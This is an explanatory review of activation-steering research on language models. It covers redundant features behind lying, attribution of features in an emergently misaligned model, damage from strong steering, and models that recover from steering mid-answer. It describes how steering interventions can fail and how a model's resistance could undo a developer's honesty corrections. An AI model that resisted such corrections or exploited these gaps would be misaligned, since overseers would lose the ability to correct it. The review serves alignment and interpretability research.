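Overlooking one copy of a feature is often more serious for steering than for monitoring. Suppose two copies each add 1 to a total, and the model lies when the total exceeds 0.5. A developer who knows about only one copy can remove it, but the other still causes the lie. To stop the lie, they would have to push the known copy down to −0.5, a change 1.5 times as large as removing it. If a later layer instead responds only to the larger copy, no change to the known copy will stop the lie.

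Different directions can also control the same behaviour. Luikham calculated one direction for lies the model told on instruction and another for lies it told unprompted. The two were almost at right angles at the last prompt token in the layer measured, but either could increase or reduce unprompted lying. Without steering, the average score for leaving out important facts was 49.7 out of 100. Subtracting the instructed-lie direction lowered it to 17.4, and subtracting the unprompted-lie direction lowered it to 14.0. The two directions may be separate controls, or later layers may combine them into one.

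Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, apply the mean difference to character traits such as sycophancy. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait in some answers and avoid it in others, then calculate the mean difference between the two sets. They can use the resulting vector to monitor or steer the trait. Sadeghi and Becker did not test character traits, but their results suggest that such a vector will usually be better for steering than for monitoring.

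A mean difference combines everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers. OpenAI researchers tried to identify the individual features behind a behaviour in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025). They studied a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health advice. From prompts that sometimes led to bad answers and sometimes to good ones, they collected 35 pairs. For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the probability of a given answer:

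attribution = −(*g* · *d*) × ((*a* − *ā*) · *d*).

Here *d* is the feature's direction, *a* is the current activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient of the answer's loss. If a feature is 3 units above its average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. The team subtracted each feature's attribution for the good answer from its attribution for the bad answer, then ranked the features by the difference.

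Many of the top 100 features could reduce misaligned behaviour when the team suppressed them one at a time, or cause it when the team activated them in a separate, well-behaved model. Features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those whose activity differed most between the two models. These results suggest that many features can control misalignment, but not that each is an independent source of it. Several features could feed into one direction, and the team didn't report results for suppressing features in combination. Like other gradient-based methods, attribution would also miss an inactive backup source.

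One feature, associated with provocative, extreme language, ranked first for both misalignment and inappropriate validation of users' beliefs. Activating it raised misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. A single feature can therefore contribute to more than one problem, and suppressing it might also affect legitimate uses, such as writing a heated political speech.

### Side effects at high strength

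A developer who can't find every source of a feature can steer the known ones harder, but strong steering damages the model's other abilities. In Luikham's experiments, strengths above 1.0 made the text less coherent and greatly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. When Galeone and colleagues steered Gemma too strongly, it repeated "Paris" over and over.

Automatic scoring can hide such a collapse. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes attempts to steer which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. One setting scored 27.6% for compliance, but 98.3% of its outputs were repetition loops.

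Steering may also be unable to supply information that a model lacks. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on obscure factual questions. This raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model had given varying wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points when it had repeated the same wrong answer. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, even when the model had sometimes answered correctly. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected false answers from five small GPT-2 and Pythia models better than chance, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, but steering corrected none of those answers.

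### When a model resists steering

A model can sometimes recover from steering while the intervention is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and boosted an unrelated feature at every token. In one example, they steered Llama 3.3 70B towards body positions and asked it how to calculate probabilities. It began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. The new answer was much better, but it still contained an odd reference to optics.

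Llama 3.3 70B explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials, and in 3.8% of all trials its last attempt was better than its first. The four smaller models successfully corrected themselves less than 1% of the time. Because the judge counted only explicit restarts, the study could have missed recoveries that happened without one.

The team ran several controls to find out what causes the recovery:

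| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | Result |
|---|---|
| No steering | No restarts in 7,892 trials |
| No steering, but the answer begins with off-topic text from a steered run | Restarts in 7% to 13.5% of trials, about 95% of them successful |
| Steering, with 26 features linked to self-correction switched off | Successful correction falls from 3.8% to 2.8% |
| Steering, with random similar features switched off | Successful correction is 4.2%, within the margin of error |

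The second row shows that reading its own off-topic words is enough to make the model restart, without detecting the steering. In a comparable test with steering on, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of trials and succeeded in about half of those, so steering interfered with the recovery.

Another experiment tested whether the restart helped only by adding relevant text to the model's context. The team took 447 successful recoveries and scored the relevance of the steered model's writing under three conditions. The writing scored 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 when the model continued from an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length, and 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording or from internal processes that counter the steering.

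The 26 features contribute to recovery, but switching them all off prevented only about a quarter of the successful corrections. Other features may have the same function, and the model can still reread the original question in the text while one direction is being steered. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that a related ability, a model's detection that someone is steering it, is similarly distributed. Switching off the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

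This kind of resistance could protect a safeguard. If someone steered a model away from refusing, the model might detect that its answer had become harmful and stop. But the same process could undo a developer's attempt to make a model more honest, because the model cannot distinguish a legitimate correction from tampering. Redundant copies of a feature could likewise hinder legitimate corrections as well as tampering.

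At 3.8%, the effect is too rare to count as a defence and is only a modest obstacle to correction. Instructing the model to stop and get back on track whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised successful correction to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed. All these tests steered the model towards irrelevant subjects, which are easy to recognise as mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues have not yet tested steering towards harmful content or greater honesty, where the model may have less reason to treat the result as an error.
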